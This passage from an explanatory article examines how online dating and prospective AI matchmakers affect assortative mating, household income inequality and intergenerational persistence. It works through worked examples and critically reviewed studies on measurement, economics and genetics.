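Overall sorting stayed flat between 2008 and 2021, though people became slightly choosier about age and sorting by race declined a little. Over the same period, meeting online went from a minority habit to the way about half of new couples met. The 3-point fall in same-race marriages is consistent with these results. As a country becomes more diverse, interracial couples become more common even if people choose exactly as before, and the model adjusts for who is available.

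The larger changes came earlier. Americans in 2020 sorted more strongly by income and skill than they did in 1960 and 1980. Cheremukhin and colleagues attribute this to changes in women's education and work. Earlier, many men chose wives with little education and low earnings, apparently expecting them to run the home. By 2020, far fewer men did, and women were more likely to choose men with the same education as their own.

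They reached this explanation partly by elimination. They simulated easier search, more segregated neighbourhoods and a different mix of singles, but none of these reproduced the trend, which left a change in preferences as the explanation. Anything missing from the model, such as a change in how couples divide the housework, would therefore also count as a change in preferences.

### What the inequality figure means

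Cheremukhin and colleagues also calculated how sorting affects income inequality between married households. They compared actual couples with couples paired at random, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when all households have the same income to 1 when one household has everything. For 2008 to 2021, the coefficient was about 0.03 higher for the actual couples. Choices based on education and on skill each account for about a third of this difference, income and age for about 15% each, and race for about 5%.

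Pairing the same people at random would not have changed inequality in 1960 or 1980. Sorting later added 3 points, which the researchers describe as about half of the rise in household income inequality since 1980. The other half comes from changes in who was getting married.

The "half" refers to the rise in inequality in the simulation, not the whole rise in inequality between real American couples. To isolate the effect of sorting, the calculation gives couples in every year incomes drawn from the same recent records, so a manager and a nurse who married in 1980 get the income of a similar couple today. This leaves out the widening gap between high and low pay.

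The 3-point increase in the Gini coefficient that the paper reports is the effect of everyone's choice of partner, including couples who met at church or in a bar. Tanzi (2024), in *Online dating lets us look for similar education levels*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune also published, wrongly attributed the increase to the dominance of dating apps. Most of it must have happened before 2008, because the contribution of sorting rose only slightly between then and 2021, while online dating was spreading.

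Apps might have increased sorting while something else reduced it by the same amount, so a flat trend doesn't prove that online dating had no effect. But it isn't evidence that apps increased inequality either.

### If AI makes choosing easier

Online dating greatly changed how people meet but had little effect on who marries whom. Cheremukhin and colleagues argue that this is because the difficulty of searching for a partner is "cognitive rather than technical". Dating sites gave people many more profiles to look at, but no greater ability to compare them. Someone who can seriously consider only five people a week gains little from having 5,000 to choose from.

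They tested this with a simulation that kept their estimated preferences for 1980 but cut the search cost to a third. The simulated people became much more selective, and sorting rose on every trait checked. Since the real data show no such rise, they conclude that the search cost never fell.

The argument has a gap because marriage data show only how much people care about a partner's type relative to how hard it is to search. If search had become twice as easy while people came to care half as much about type, the pattern of marriages would be the same. The cognitive limit is a plausible explanation of the data, but the researchers didn't measure it.

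If they are right, AI matchmaking could succeed where dating sites failed, because software can compare thousands of people without getting tired. In the invented example, cutting the effort of comparing people to a third raised the share of approaches that go to fellow graduates from 73% to 95%. Inequality would also have plenty of room to grow. Cheremukhin and colleagues found that income inequality among American couples today is only slightly higher than it would be if people paired at random, and much lower than if they paired strictly with their own kind.

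But their model leaves out personal fit. It treats two graduates of the same age, race, income and occupation as interchangeable, so better information can only help people target a type more precisely. In the earlier example of Ruth's matchmaker, better information made a man's group matter less, because it showed which men suited her personally. An AI will increase sorting if it gets better at matching lawyers with lawyers, and reduce it if it gets better at matching people who enjoy each other's company. Software can already identify lawyers but has barely begun to predict fit, so an increase seems more likely for now.

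One survey gives a reason to doubt even that. Education filters already let online daters find graduates with almost no mental effort, but only 15% of those surveyed by Hwang and colleagues had used one. Most people may not want a partner with the same schooling badly enough to insist on it. If so, there would be no reason for a matchmaker that followed their wishes to sort them more strongly by education, though one that relied on education because it couldn't predict anything else might still do so.

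### How far the precedent reaches

Online dating removed far fewer of the obstacles to meeting than it might have. In Ciscato's model, removing all of them would lower the share of same-race couples by more than 30 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for Tinder. Most of what keeps the races apart must therefore remain even when strangers can see each other's profiles.

Part of it may be fear of rejection, which an AI matchmaker could ease. The matchmaker could also take over the search for a partner, which matters because Ciscato found that searching online takes a lot of effort but tends to produce good matches.

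Ciscato simulated a market in which meeting someone of another race was as easy as meeting someone of one's own. Black women and Hispanic men benefited most, because they outnumber the potential partners in their own group. The gap between white and Black women in the chance of having a partner shrank from 13.7% to 7.8%. Relationships in the simulation also became shorter, and fewer people had a partner at any one time, because it was easier to find somebody new. A matchmaker that learned from existing replies, as Ruth's did, would deliver few of these gains.

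eHarmony, with its long questionnaire, is the closest predecessor of the AI matchmakers. Its popularity was associated with slightly fewer same-race marriages, and the desktop sites of its era seem to have weakened sorting by education. This evidence is mildly encouraging, but it rests on one small estimate and another that uses a weak instrument. Ershov and colleagues also cite Marc Goñi's research on the nineteenth-century British aristocracy, where the opposite happened and easier search for a spouse led to more sorting.

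Online dating may also have had little overall effect because its platforms had opposing effects. Tinder and eHarmony seem to have slightly increased mixing between social groups, while Match.com and Zoosk seem to have reduced it. The effects of AI matchmakers might not cancel out. If several companies built their services on the same language model, and that model favoured partners of the same class or caste, all of the services would steer users towards such partners.

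Any change would take years to show up in household statistics. Suppose a quarter of newlyweds met through AI matchmakers, and 60% of these couples had the same level of education instead of today's 44%. The share of all newlyweds with the same level of education would rise by 4 points, which is more than any of the eleven dating platforms appears to have caused. But if only 3% of married couples are newlyweds, the share among all married couples would rise by about 0.12 points a year, or one point in roughly eight years.

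## Effects on inequality between households

Suppose two lawyers earn $100,000 each and two shop assistants earn $40,000 each. If the lawyers marry each other and the shop assistants marry each other, one household has $200,000 and the other has $80,000. If each lawyer marries a shop assistant, both households have $140,000. Each person's earnings are the same in both cases, but household incomes are unequal only when people marry within their own occupation.

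The next table extends this to a large population in which half the men and half the women are lawyers and the rest are shop assistants. The Gini coefficient is half the average income gap between two randomly chosen households, divided by average household income.

| Who marries whom | Household incomes | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers with shop assistants | All $140,000 | 0 |
| Random pairing | 25% $200,000, 50% $140,000, 25% $80,000 | 0.16 |
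| Like with like | 50% $200,000, 50% $80,000 | 0.21 |

The coefficient among the individuals is also 0.21. Marriage doesn't make incomes more unequal here, even when sorting is complete. Pooling two incomes usually evens out some of the differences between people, and sorting weakens this effect.

### The spread of a couple's income

The variance of a set of incomes is the average squared distance from their mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. If *x* is the husband's income and *y* is the wife's, the variance of their joint income is

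Var(x + y) = Var(x) + Var(y) + 2 × r × SD(x) × SD(y),

where *r* is the correlation between spouses' incomes. It is 0 when the two incomes have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line. Only the last term depends on who marries whom.

A matchmaker that raised the correlation between spouses' incomes from 0.2 to 0.4, which would be an enormous change, would increase the standard deviation of couples' incomes by about 8%. This assumes that men's and women's incomes are equally spread out. The standard deviation of couples' incomes is then proportional to √(1 + r), where r is the correlation, so it would be multiplied by √(1.4 ÷ 1.2), or about 1.08.

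The effect is smaller if women earn little. If no wives have paid work, SD(y) is zero and the last term disappears. A banker's household income is then the same whether his wife has a degree or left school at 15. The same change in correlation has a larger effect when wives' incomes vary more.

| Spread of wives' incomes, relative to husbands' | Rise in couples' SD when r goes from 0.2 to 0.4 |
|---|---|
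| 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.7% |
| 100% | 8.0% |

American wives earned a much larger share of their households' earnings in 2005 than in 1960, according to census data in *Marry Your Like* (Greenwood, Guner and colleagues, 2014). At the 80th percentile of household income, wives' share of earnings rose from 16% to 34%, and the share of wives with paid work rose from 42% to 77%. At the 20th percentile, wives' share of earnings rose from 13% to 25%.

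### Re-pairing couples on paper

Researchers estimate how much sorting adds to inequality by hypothetically re-pairing spouses and recalculating the Gini coefficient. Greenwood and colleagues divided couples into types by the husband's education, the wife's education and whether she worked. They recorded the incomes of each type, adjusted for household size, then changed the number of couples of each type without changing those incomes.

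In 2005, 13.2% of husbands and 11.8% of wives had a postgraduate education. If couples had been paired at random, both partners would have had one in 1.6% of couples (13.2% × 11.8%). The actual share was 5.3%, and these couples had more than twice the average household income. Random pairing would therefore replace many of them with couples in which only one partner has a postgraduate education.

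Researchers can also model how the people of 2005 would have paired by education if they had followed the patterns of 1960. They start with a table of 1960 couples, arranged by each spouse's education, and scale its rows until the totals match the education of husbands in 2005. They then scale the columns to match the wives of 2005, and repeat both steps until all the totals fit. This preserves the 1960 tendency to marry within one's own education level.

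*Marry Your Like* originally reported that random pairing would have cut the 2005 Gini coefficient from 0.43 to 0.34, cancelling the rise in inequality since 1960. *Corrigendum to Marry Your Like* (Greenwood, Guner and colleagues, 2015) corrected the 0.34 to 0.420. The original paper's abstract on EconPapers, a database of economics research, still gives 0.34, so anyone who reads only the abstract will greatly overestimate the effect of sorting.

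| Gini coefficient, corrected | 1960 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual households | 0.342 | 0.430 |
| Couples paired at random | 0.334 | 0.420 |
| Couples paired as in the other year | 0.344 | 0.429 |
| As many single households as in the other year | 0.382 | 0.393 |

The correction also reduces the estimated equalising effect of wives' work to about a sixth of its earlier size. If couples had paired at random in 2005 and wives had worked only as much as in 1960, the coefficient would have been 0.437 instead of 0.420. Wives' earnings therefore made households somewhat more equal, even though they also increased the effect that sorting could have on inequality.

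### Adding to inequality without explaining its rise

Sorting by education added 0.008 to the Gini coefficient in 1960 and 0.010 in 2005. The coefficient rose by 0.088 between those years. If Americans in 2005 had paired as they did in 1960, it would have been only 0.001 lower, so changes in sorting explain about 1% of the rise.

Eika, Mogstad and Zafar (2019), in *Educational Assortative Mating and Household Income Inequality*, studied Denmark, Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country, sorting by education accounted for a noticeable part of household income inequality at any given time, but changes in sorting barely affected its trend.

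Pay changed much more than who married whom. In 1960, American couples in which neither partner had finished high school had 77% of average household income, but by 2005 such couples had 41%. For couples in which both partners had a postgraduate education, the figure rose from 176% to 219%. Household inequality can therefore grow a lot even if marriage patterns stay the same.

Cheremukhin and colleagues' larger estimate of 0.03 covers other traits as well as education. Education accounts for about 0.01 of it, which matches the corrected figure. The two studies still disagree about the rise, partly because Cheremukhin and colleagues used recent incomes for every year.

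In 2005, about 48% of American couples had the same level of education, compared with 24% under random pairing. Those extra 24 points went with an increase of 0.010 in the Gini coefficient. If the effect is proportional and AI matchmakers raised the share of same-education newlyweds by 4 points, as in the earlier example, a rough guess is that the coefficient would rise by about 0.002. That would take decades, because the change would have to spread to all married couples. A matchmaker that also sorted people by income and occupation might have three times that effect, or about 0.005, which is still small compared with the coefficient's rise since 1960.

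### Earnings depend on the marriage

Re-pairing assumes that people would earn the same whomever they married, or at least that new couples would earn the same as existing couples of their type. Either assumption could be wrong, and the resulting estimate could be too high or too low.

If the two lawyers and the two shop assistants swap partners on paper, both households earn $140,000. But perhaps the male lawyer's new wife would give up her job to look after their children, while the female lawyer's new husband would keep his. The households would then earn $100,000 and $140,000, so re-pairing them on paper would exaggerate how equal they would become.

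Now suppose one of the married lawyers had cut her hours to be with the children and earned only $50,000. A researcher who re-paired the couples using their actual incomes would predict household incomes of $140,000 and $90,000. If she would have worked full time with a different husband, both households would have had $140,000, so the calculation understates how equal they would become.

Greenwood and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the incomes of real mixed couples, but some kinds of mixed couple are very rare. In 2005, only about one couple in a thousand had a husband with a postgraduate education and a wife without a high-school diploma. Random pairing would produce about nine in a thousand, and Greenwood and colleagues assume that all nine would have the same income as the one that exists.

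Men without a high-school diploma who married college graduates were probably unusual. In 1960, their household incomes were 124% of the average, compared with 77% for men whose wives also had no diploma. The wives' pay may explain some of this difference, but men who married graduates probably also earned more than other men with the same schooling. If so, the method wrongly treats part of the husbands' earning power as an effect of whom they married.

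People may also study partly to improve their marriage prospects. If graduates increasingly marry each other, a degree brings a richer spouse as well as a better job, so more people who can afford college may go. Re-pairing couples doesn't capture this effect because it keeps everyone's education fixed. Economists who have modelled the choice of education found that changes in the incentives to marry someone similar contributed substantially to the rise in American household inequality. But their results depend on assumptions about why people study and marry, which are much harder to check than data on who married whom.

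### Has sorting by education increased?

Researchers disagree about whether sorting by education has increased. The main difficulty is that many more people now have degrees, especially women. Couples with two graduates would have become more common even if everyone had paired at random, and each measure of sorting adjusts for this differently.

*Changes in Marital Sorting* (Chiappori, Costa Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared American couples with a partner born in the 1950s and couples with a partner born between 1970 and 1975, all surveyed at ages 35 to 44. These figures from the paper, combined into two levels of education, are percentages of all couples in each generation.

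| | Graduate woman | Other woman |
|---|---|---|
| **1950s:** graduate man | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| **1950s:** other man | 8.0 | 60.7 |
| **1970s:** graduate man | 28.4 | 9.4 |
| **1970s:** other man | 13.9 | 48.4 |

One common measure is the *odds ratio*. In the older generation, the ratio of graduate to non-graduate partners was 17.9 to 13.5 (about 1.33) among graduate men and 8.0 to 60.7 (about 0.13) among other men. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of about 10, whereas random pairing would give 1.

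| Measure | 1950s | 1970s | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of couples with the same level | 78.5% | 76.7% | Fell |
| Odds ratio | 10.1 | 10.5 | Rose |
| Same-level couples compared with random pairing | 1.33 | 1.48 | Rose |
| Graduate couples compared with random pairing | 2.2 | 1.8 | Fell |

The fall for graduate couples is misleading because the ratio's maximum is lower for larger groups. Chiappori and colleagues give an extreme example. In one generation, 10% of people are graduates and half of them marry other graduates. In the next, 50% are graduates and all of them marry other graduates. Sorting among graduates has become complete, yet the ratio falls from 5 to 2.

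The odds ratio avoids this problem. It would stay the same if the number of graduate women doubled and the additional ones married graduates and other men in the same proportions as before. Chiappori and colleagues consider this property especially important here because women's education changed so much between the two generations. They also present proofs that particular sets of reasonable requirements single out the odds ratio, the share of same-level couples, and the comparison of all same-level couples with random pairing.

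Those proofs contain errors. In *A Note on Assortativeness Measures*, Imamura, Otani and colleagues (2025) found other measures that meet the stated requirements, including one that counts each mixed couple as half a match. They repaired the results for the odds ratio and the comparison with random pairing by adding requirements. For the odds ratio, the error matters only when at least one kind of couple doesn't exist, so the argument for using it on American data still holds. The errors don't affect the figures in the tables.

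Even a good measure can give different results depending on how researchers group people. When Chiappori and colleagues used five levels of education instead of two, the share of same-level couples rose by 0.7 points instead of falling by almost 2. Sorting had increased between college graduates and people who had attended college without finishing a degree, but it had probably decreased between college graduates and postgraduates. A basic requirement for any measure is that it shows more sorting when there are more same-level couples and everyone's education stays the same. Chiappori and colleagues prove that any measure meeting this requirement will rank some pairs of populations differently under different groupings.

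*Trends and Structure of Educational Assortative Mating* (Ciscato, 2026) has the longest recent series, covering about 1.66 million American couples surveyed between 1962 and 2025. Its measure of sorting combines the odds ratios between five levels of education. Sorting peaked in 1992–1996 at 22% above its 1962–1966 level, fell until the mid-2000s, and has since been stable or risen slightly. In 2021–2025 it was 16% above the 1962–1966 level.

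The long-run rise in sorting by education may partly reflect a change in the survey, which recorded years of schooling before 1992 and has recorded diplomas and degrees since then. Ciscato's measure jumps in 1992. The long-run rise was smaller when he combined people who had finished high school with those who hadn't, which removes some of the inconsistency. The data since 1992 are easier to compare and cover the whole spread of online dating. During that spread, sorting by education did not rise above its mid-1990s level.

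Ciscato also found that a single scale, from least to most educated, accounts for 93% to 98% of the sorting he measured. Couples far apart in education are rare, whereas if people simply preferred their own level, graduates who married outside it would have no reason to favour people who had attended some college over high-school dropouts. The pattern fits Becker's idea that partners' education is worth more when combined, although universities and workplaces also bring people of similar education together. High-school dropouts have become increasingly isolated from everyone else, which concentrates low earning power in the same households.

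The dispute over measures matters less for inequality than it might seem. Whichever measure is right, the share of couples with two graduates rose from 17.9% to 28.4% between the two generations. Researchers disagree only about how much of that increase to attribute to sorting and how much to more people having degrees.

### People who live without a partner

People who stay single don't pool their income with anyone. Two shop assistants earning $40,000 each can share one rent if they live together, and can get by on one income if either loses a job. A single parent also has to support children on one income, often while paying for childcare or working fewer hours.

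The share of households that are single seems to affect inequality more than whom people marry. In Greenwood and colleagues' corrected figures, returning that share to its 1960 level would lower the 2005 Gini coefficient by 0.037, nearly four times as much as pairing all couples at random. Starting from 1960, raising the share to its 2005 level accounts for about 45% of the rise in inequality. Brookings' *The rich marrying the rich makes the income gap worse*, a commentary on this research, also concludes that the growth of single-parent households has had a much larger effect than sorting in marriage.

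These figures probably overstate what more marriages would achieve, because low pay is one reason people stay single. A man who can't find steady work would not start earning a typical husband's wage just because he married. Until the early 1980s, American men were about equally likely to be single regardless of education, but Ciscato finds that less educated men are now much more likely to be single than graduates. Among women, those with postgraduate degrees were the most likely to be single in the 1960s and are now the least likely.

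An AI matchmaker could affect inequality more by changing who finds a partner at all than by changing how similar partners are. If it helped low earners form lasting couples, it could make households more equal even if they all married other low earners. If it made people hold out longer for someone better, as Ershov and colleagues suspect phone apps do, it could make households less equal. A campus service such as Ditto excludes most of the less educated men who are now the most likely to be single.

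## Effects across generations

Sorting can affect how unequal the next generation is and how closely children's positions follow those of their parents. A child of two lawyers grows up with two high salaries and two parents who know how to apply to a university, while a child of two shop assistants may have neither advantage. If lawyers marry shop assistants instead, each of their children has one parent from each occupation.

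### A simple model of inheritance

Suppose a single number, such as years of schooling above or below the average, describes a person's position in society. A child's position is

*b* × (the average of the parents' positions) + chance.

If *b* is 0.6, parents who average two more years of schooling than other people can expect their child to have 1.2 years more. The chance term, which has a variance of 1, covers everything else that happens to the child, from a good teacher to a long illness. The correlation between partners' positions is *r*.

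If people pair at random, the parents' average varies half as much as individual positions do, because a highly educated parent often has a less educated partner. If partners always match, it varies just as much. In general, its variance is (1 + r)/2 times that of individuals. Each generation multiplies this by b² and adds 1 for chance, so the variance eventually settles at

1 ÷ (1 − b²(1 + r)/2).

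The correlation between a child and one parent, which measures persistence, settles at

b(1 + r)/2.

The next table shows what happens when the correlation between partners rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The spread is the standard deviation of people's positions.

| | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence when r = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Persistence when r = 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Long-run rise in persistence | 13% | 13% |
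| Rise in spread after one generation | 2% | 4% |
| Long-run rise in spread | 3% | 12% |

Persistence rises by the same proportion in both columns because a father's position now predicts the mother's more accurately. The effect on the spread depends heavily on *b*. When *b* is 0.6, only about a fifth of a family's advantage is left after three generations, so the extra differences that sorting creates soon fade. When *b* is 0.9, almost three-quarters is left, and the differences accumulate.

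### Why two studies of sorting disagree

Kremer (1997), in *How Much does Sorting Increase Inequality?*, used a model of this kind and concluded that sorting hardly affects inequality. He estimated *b* at about 0.4, using a survey that has followed American families since 1968. At that value, raising the correlation between spouses' education from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase the long-run spread of education by only 1%, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the spread by 1.4%. For the rise to 0.9 to increase the spread by 10%, *b* would have to be about 0.78.

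Fernández and Rogerson (2000), in *Sorting and Long-Run Inequality*, used the same survey and found that a large increase in sorting would widen the spread of incomes by 15%. When they applied Kremer's method to data generated from their own model, they got a *b* of about 0.5, which is still too small to produce such a large effect in the simple model. Their effect is larger because sorting changes the number of graduates, which in turn changes pay.

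In Fernández and Rogerson's data, 81% of children went to college if both parents had gone, 63% if one had, and 30% if neither had. One college-educated parent therefore provides more than half the benefit of two. They assumed that couples in which neither partner went to college have three children and other couples have two.

Suppose two college-educated people each marry someone who didn't go to college. The two couples have four children in total, of whom about 2.5 go to college on average. If the two college-educated people had married each other, and the other two had done the same, the four adults would have had five children, and about 2.5 would still have gone. Sorting by education therefore lowers the share of children who go to college from 63% to about 50%.

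When graduates are scarcer, employers pay them more relative to other workers. In Fernández and Rogerson's simulation, raising the correlation between spouses' education from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced the share of people who went to college from 55% to 52% and increased their pay from 1.9 to 2.1 times that of other workers. The spread of incomes grew by 15% (on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same at any income), and nearly all of that growth came from the change in relative pay. If relative pay had stayed the same, the spread would have grown by about half of one per cent. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about income, since their findings on education are largely consistent.

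The simulated effect can be much larger. If lower wages meant that couples without a college education could afford to send only one child to college, the share who go would fall to 42%, and the spread of incomes would grow by more than half. This scenario is less convincing than the main result because the researchers had no firm data on the costs that would cause it.

The main result is also probably a little high, because the model assumes that parents who didn't go to college have 50% more children than those who did. In the survey, they had only about 21% more. If family sizes were equal, the spread would grow by 10% instead of 15%.

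Either way, the simulated change in sorting is large, cutting the share of couples with only one college-educated partner from about 20% to 5%. In the earlier example, AI matchmakers raised the share of newlyweds with the same education by 4 percentage points. If that change spread to all couples and the share of mixed couples fell by the same 4 points, a proportional guess is that income inequality on this measure would rise by about 4% over several generations.

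### What in-laws reveal about sorting

Years of schooling may be a poor measure of what parents pass on. Two parents with the same degree can differ in contacts, ambition, savings and knowledge of how schools work. If partners also resemble each other in these respects, studies of schooling underestimate both *b* and *r*.

Collado, Ortuño-Ortín and Stuhler (2022), in *Estimating Intergenerational and Assortative Processes in Extended Family Data*, looked for such hidden resemblance among in-laws. They used official records for a random 35% of Swedes born between 1932 and 1967, along with their parents, siblings and children. They could trace links from a man to his wife, her brother, the brother's wife, and so on through up to five marriages. These people mostly belong to similar generations, so their schooling is easier to compare than that of a man and his great-grandfather.

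If people resembled their spouses and siblings only in schooling, the resemblance would fade quickly among more distant relatives by blood or marriage. The expected correlation between a man and his wife's brother would be about 0.18, the product of the correlation between spouses (0.49) and the correlation between brothers and sisters (0.375).

| Relative of a man | Expected correlation in schooling | Observed |
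|---|---|---|
| Wife's brother | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Wife's brother's wife's brother | 0.03 | 0.16 |

The first and second men in the table aren't blood relatives and may never have met, yet their schooling is far more alike than the calculation predicts. Collado and colleagues conclude that families share advantages that schooling doesn't capture. In their model, the correlation in these hidden advantages is 0.75 between partners and 0.59 between fathers and sons. The father-son correlation in schooling is 0.38.

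In the simple model, those two figures give a *b* of about 0.67. If people paired at random and *b* stayed the same, the correlation between fathers and sons would be about 0.33 instead of 0.59. On this evidence, sorting accounts for over 40% of the persistence of hidden advantage in Sweden, far more than the studies of schooling alone suggest.

The model also predicts correlations in schooling of 0.21 between a man and his grandfather and 0.12 between a man and his great-grandfather. A Swedish dataset that the researchers hadn't used to fit the model gives 0.23 and 0.11. The fit is worse for cousins, whose resemblance the model underestimates by about a quarter, and for the most distant in-laws. The cousins in the sample were unusually close in age, which made them look more alike and explains part of the underestimate.

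### Four centuries of English families

In *The inheritance of social status*, Clark (2023) traced 422,374 people with rare surnames in England between 1600 and 2022. He compared relatives as distant as fourth cousins on measures such as occupation, literacy and house value. For people born in the twentieth century, the correlation in house values was 0.34 between siblings, 0.21 between first cousins, 0.14 between second cousins and 0.08 between fourth cousins.

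With each step outward in the family tree, the correlation falls to about 79% of its previous value. Clark found nearly the same rate for every measure and period, and concluded that mass schooling and the welfare state had not increased social mobility. In the simple model, a *b* of 1 and a correlation of 0.57 between partners would give this rate, since (1 + 0.57)/2 is about 0.79. Genetic inheritance would produce a *b* of 1, because a child's genetic value is on average midway between those of the parents. But Clark acknowledges that his data cannot prove that genes cause social status.

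His critics Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same data in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* and point out that money, homes and knowledge pass down the same family lines as genes. Among people born between 1780 and 1859, the kinds of relatives whose fathers had more similar wealth also had more similar occupations, with a correlation of 0.91. A pattern that fits genetic inheritance may therefore fit the inheritance of wealth just as well.

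Benning and colleagues also found that Clark had counted the same people many times. One of his analyses used 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins drawn from only 1,878 individuals. When they used one pair per surname, distant cousins looked much more alike, and correlations between parents and children generally fell over time. This casts serious doubt on the claim that mobility never changed, but doesn't quite refute it, because the correlation between parents and children can also fall when a measure such as occupation becomes a less reliable sign of a family's underlying status.

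Clark's results fit a purely genetic explanation, while Collado and colleagues concluded that people sort mainly on non-genetic advantages. *Understanding indirect assortative mating and its intergenerational consequences for educational attainment* (Sunde, Eilertsen and Torvik, 2025) attributes much of this disagreement to the models. Clark's model omits environments that relatives share. Collado and colleagues' Swedish model assumes that partners are no more genetically alike than their schooling implies, so it treats any further resemblance as non-genetic.

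Sunde and colleagues built a model that allows both and applied it to 1.5 million Norwegians, including twins and their partners. Because identical twins share more of their genes than other siblings do, comparing their families helps separate genes from upbringing. The researchers estimate a correlation of 0.34 between partners in genes related to education, and attribute about 38% of the resemblance in education between parents and children to the environment. These are probably the best of the three studies' estimates on this point, because the answer wasn't built into the model, but they come from a single country.

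### Wealth and family ties

Inherited money is the clearest case in which *b* could be close to 1. If every couple has two children and leaves them everything it inherited, each child receives the average of what the two parents inherited.

Suppose two people inherit £1 million each, two others inherit nothing, and each couple has two children. If the heirs marry each other, their children receive £1 million each and the other couple's children receive nothing. If each heir marries someone without an inheritance, all four children receive £500,000. In the simple model, raising the correlation between partners from 0.5 to 0.7 widens the long-run spread by 29% when *b* is 1 and by 3% when *b* is 0.6. Taxes, spending and bad investments lower *b* in practice.

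Clark found that wealth at death persisted more strongly than his other measures, at 0.84 per step for people born from 1780 to 1859 and 0.86 for those born from 1860 to 1919. He left wealth out of his genetic analysis, partly because it passed differently through men and women. Research on England from 1754 to 2023, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Matriline versus Patriline* (2024), found that the wealth of the father's family predicted a child's wealth much better than the wealth of the mother's family did. For most other outcomes, including schooling and occupation, the two sides mattered about equally.

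This imbalance weakens the effect of sorting. If only the father's wealth reached the children, it wouldn't matter to them whether he married a rich woman, just as a wife's education didn't affect household income when she had no paid work. Where daughters now inherit as much as sons, sorting by family wealth should matter more than these historical figures suggest.

*The origins of large-scale structure in family networks* (Mohr, Bjerre-Nielsen and Lehmann, 2025) tested whether sorting divides a country into separate clans, using records of nearly all Danish parents and children from 1953 to 2018. The study simulated family trees in which people had the observed numbers of children but chose partners in different ways. Whether partners resembled each other in age, education and birthplace made little difference to the overall shape of the network. People who had children with more than one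 partner, about 10% of parents, mattered much more, because they linked families decades before any children grew up. A matchmaker could therefore affect who is related to whom more by leading people to change partners more often than by making partners more alike, although the study doesn't measure how advantage passes through those ties.

### How sorting changes genetic differences

Thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect, influence traits such as height and education. If people pair at random, a child often inherits variants that raise a trait from one parent and variants that lower it from the other, and these partly cancel out. If tall people marry each other and short people do the same, more children inherit variants from both parents that push their height in the same direction. As long as everyone has the same number of children, the variants don't become more or less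 common and average height stays the same, but more people end up very tall or very short.

*Heritability* is the share of the variation in a trait, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences. In the long run, pairing on a trait multiplies its genetic variance by

1 ÷ (1 − r h²),

where *r* is the correlation between partners in the trait and *h*² is its long-run heritability. Hlynsson (2026), in *A High-Dimensional Perspective of Assortative Mating*, traces the formula to work by the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. Here is what it gives for a trait whose heritability would be 0.5 under random pairing.

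| Correlation between partners | Long-run heritability | Genetic variance | Overall spread of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 1.58 | 1.14 |

In the last row, genetic variance grows by 58% but the trait's overall spread grows by only 14%, because pairing doesn't change the variation that comes from the environment.

These changes are slow. In Hlynsson's simulations of 100,000 people, the population took about 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, to settle. People also already tend to choose partners similar to themselves, so a matchmaker would add to an existing pattern. If the correlation between partners on a trait had long been 0.5 and suddenly rose to 0.6 across the whole country, the spread of the trait would grow by less than 1% in the next generation.

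*Modeling assortative mating and genetic similarities between partners, siblings, and in-laws* (Torvik et al., 2022) estimated the correlation between partners' genes at 0.37 for education, 0.13 for height and 0.08 for depression. Siblings normally have a genetic correlation of 0.5, but for education it was 0.68. This is almost exactly the 0.685 that theory predicts after many generations of sorting at 0.37, calculated as (1 + 0.37)/2. If sorting has gone on that long, genetic variance for education is already about 1.6 times what random pairing would produce.

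A later study, *Genetic similarity between relatives provides evidence on the presence and history of assortative mating* (2024), instead found evidence that the process is incomplete. Parents, children and siblings were less alike in education-related genes than they would be if it were complete, while more distant relatives were more alike. Some of the genetic effect of past sorting may therefore still be to come, whatever matchmakers do.

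### Environment and group differences

Researchers estimate genetic effects on education by checking which variants are more common in people with more schooling. These variants don't necessarily cause people to stay in school, since they may just be more common in regions with good universities. According to the review *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* (2025), spouses resemble each other most in DNA related to ancestry and next most in DNA related to education. Some of the apparent matching on education could therefore reflect people marrying within their own region or ethnic group.

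Statistical corrections help but don't always work. Benning and colleagues report that even the largest genetic studies of height, a much simpler trait than education, turned out in 2019 to contain this kind of error. Each variant's error was tiny, but the errors added up when researchers combined many variants into one score.

The genetic results also don't explain why one ethnic group or social class has more schooling or better health than another. Heritability describes differences within a population, and two populations can differ on average entirely because of their surroundings. Benning and colleagues give the example of asthma in the United States, where African Americans breathe more polluted air. A careless genetic study of Black and white Americans would find millions of variants correlated with asthma because those variants are more common in one group, even if none of them affected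 the lungs.

*Genes, culture, and scientific racism* (2024) similarly criticizes Clark's work, arguing that models without cultural transmission can make inequality look natural and inevitable. The criticism also applies to the formulas in this section. If families pass on wealth as faithfully as genes, the simple model makes the same predictions for both, even though a government can tax wealth or pay for schools.

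### Pairing on several traits at once

Real couples match on many traits at once. Hlynsson cites Yengo and colleagues (2018) and Border and colleagues (2022) among the studies that have found complex patterns of resemblance between partners. For example, educated people may pair with healthy people as well as with other educated people.

If people with one trait tend to marry people with another, the two traits can become genetically linked even if no gene affects both. When a highly educated woman marries a very healthy man, for example, their children tend to inherit variants that favour both education and health. After enough such marriages, people with one set of variants tend to have the other as well. Researchers who find this link could then wrongly conclude that the same genes cause both traits.

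Hlynsson extends the older formula to any number of traits. The method uses a table of correlations between each trait in one partner and each trait in the other to find the combinations of traits on which partners match independently. In the simplest cases, the formula 1 ÷ (1 − r h²) applies to each combination separately.

Suppose education and health are genetically uncorrelated at first and each have a heritability of 0.5. One partner's education has a correlation of 0.3 with the other's health, but partners don't match on either trait alone. The sum of the two traits is then positively correlated between partners, so its genetic variance grows by 20% in the long run. The difference between the traits is negatively correlated between partners, so its genetic variance shrinks by 12%. This produces a genetic correlation of about 0.15 between education and health, although each trait varies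 only slightly more than before.

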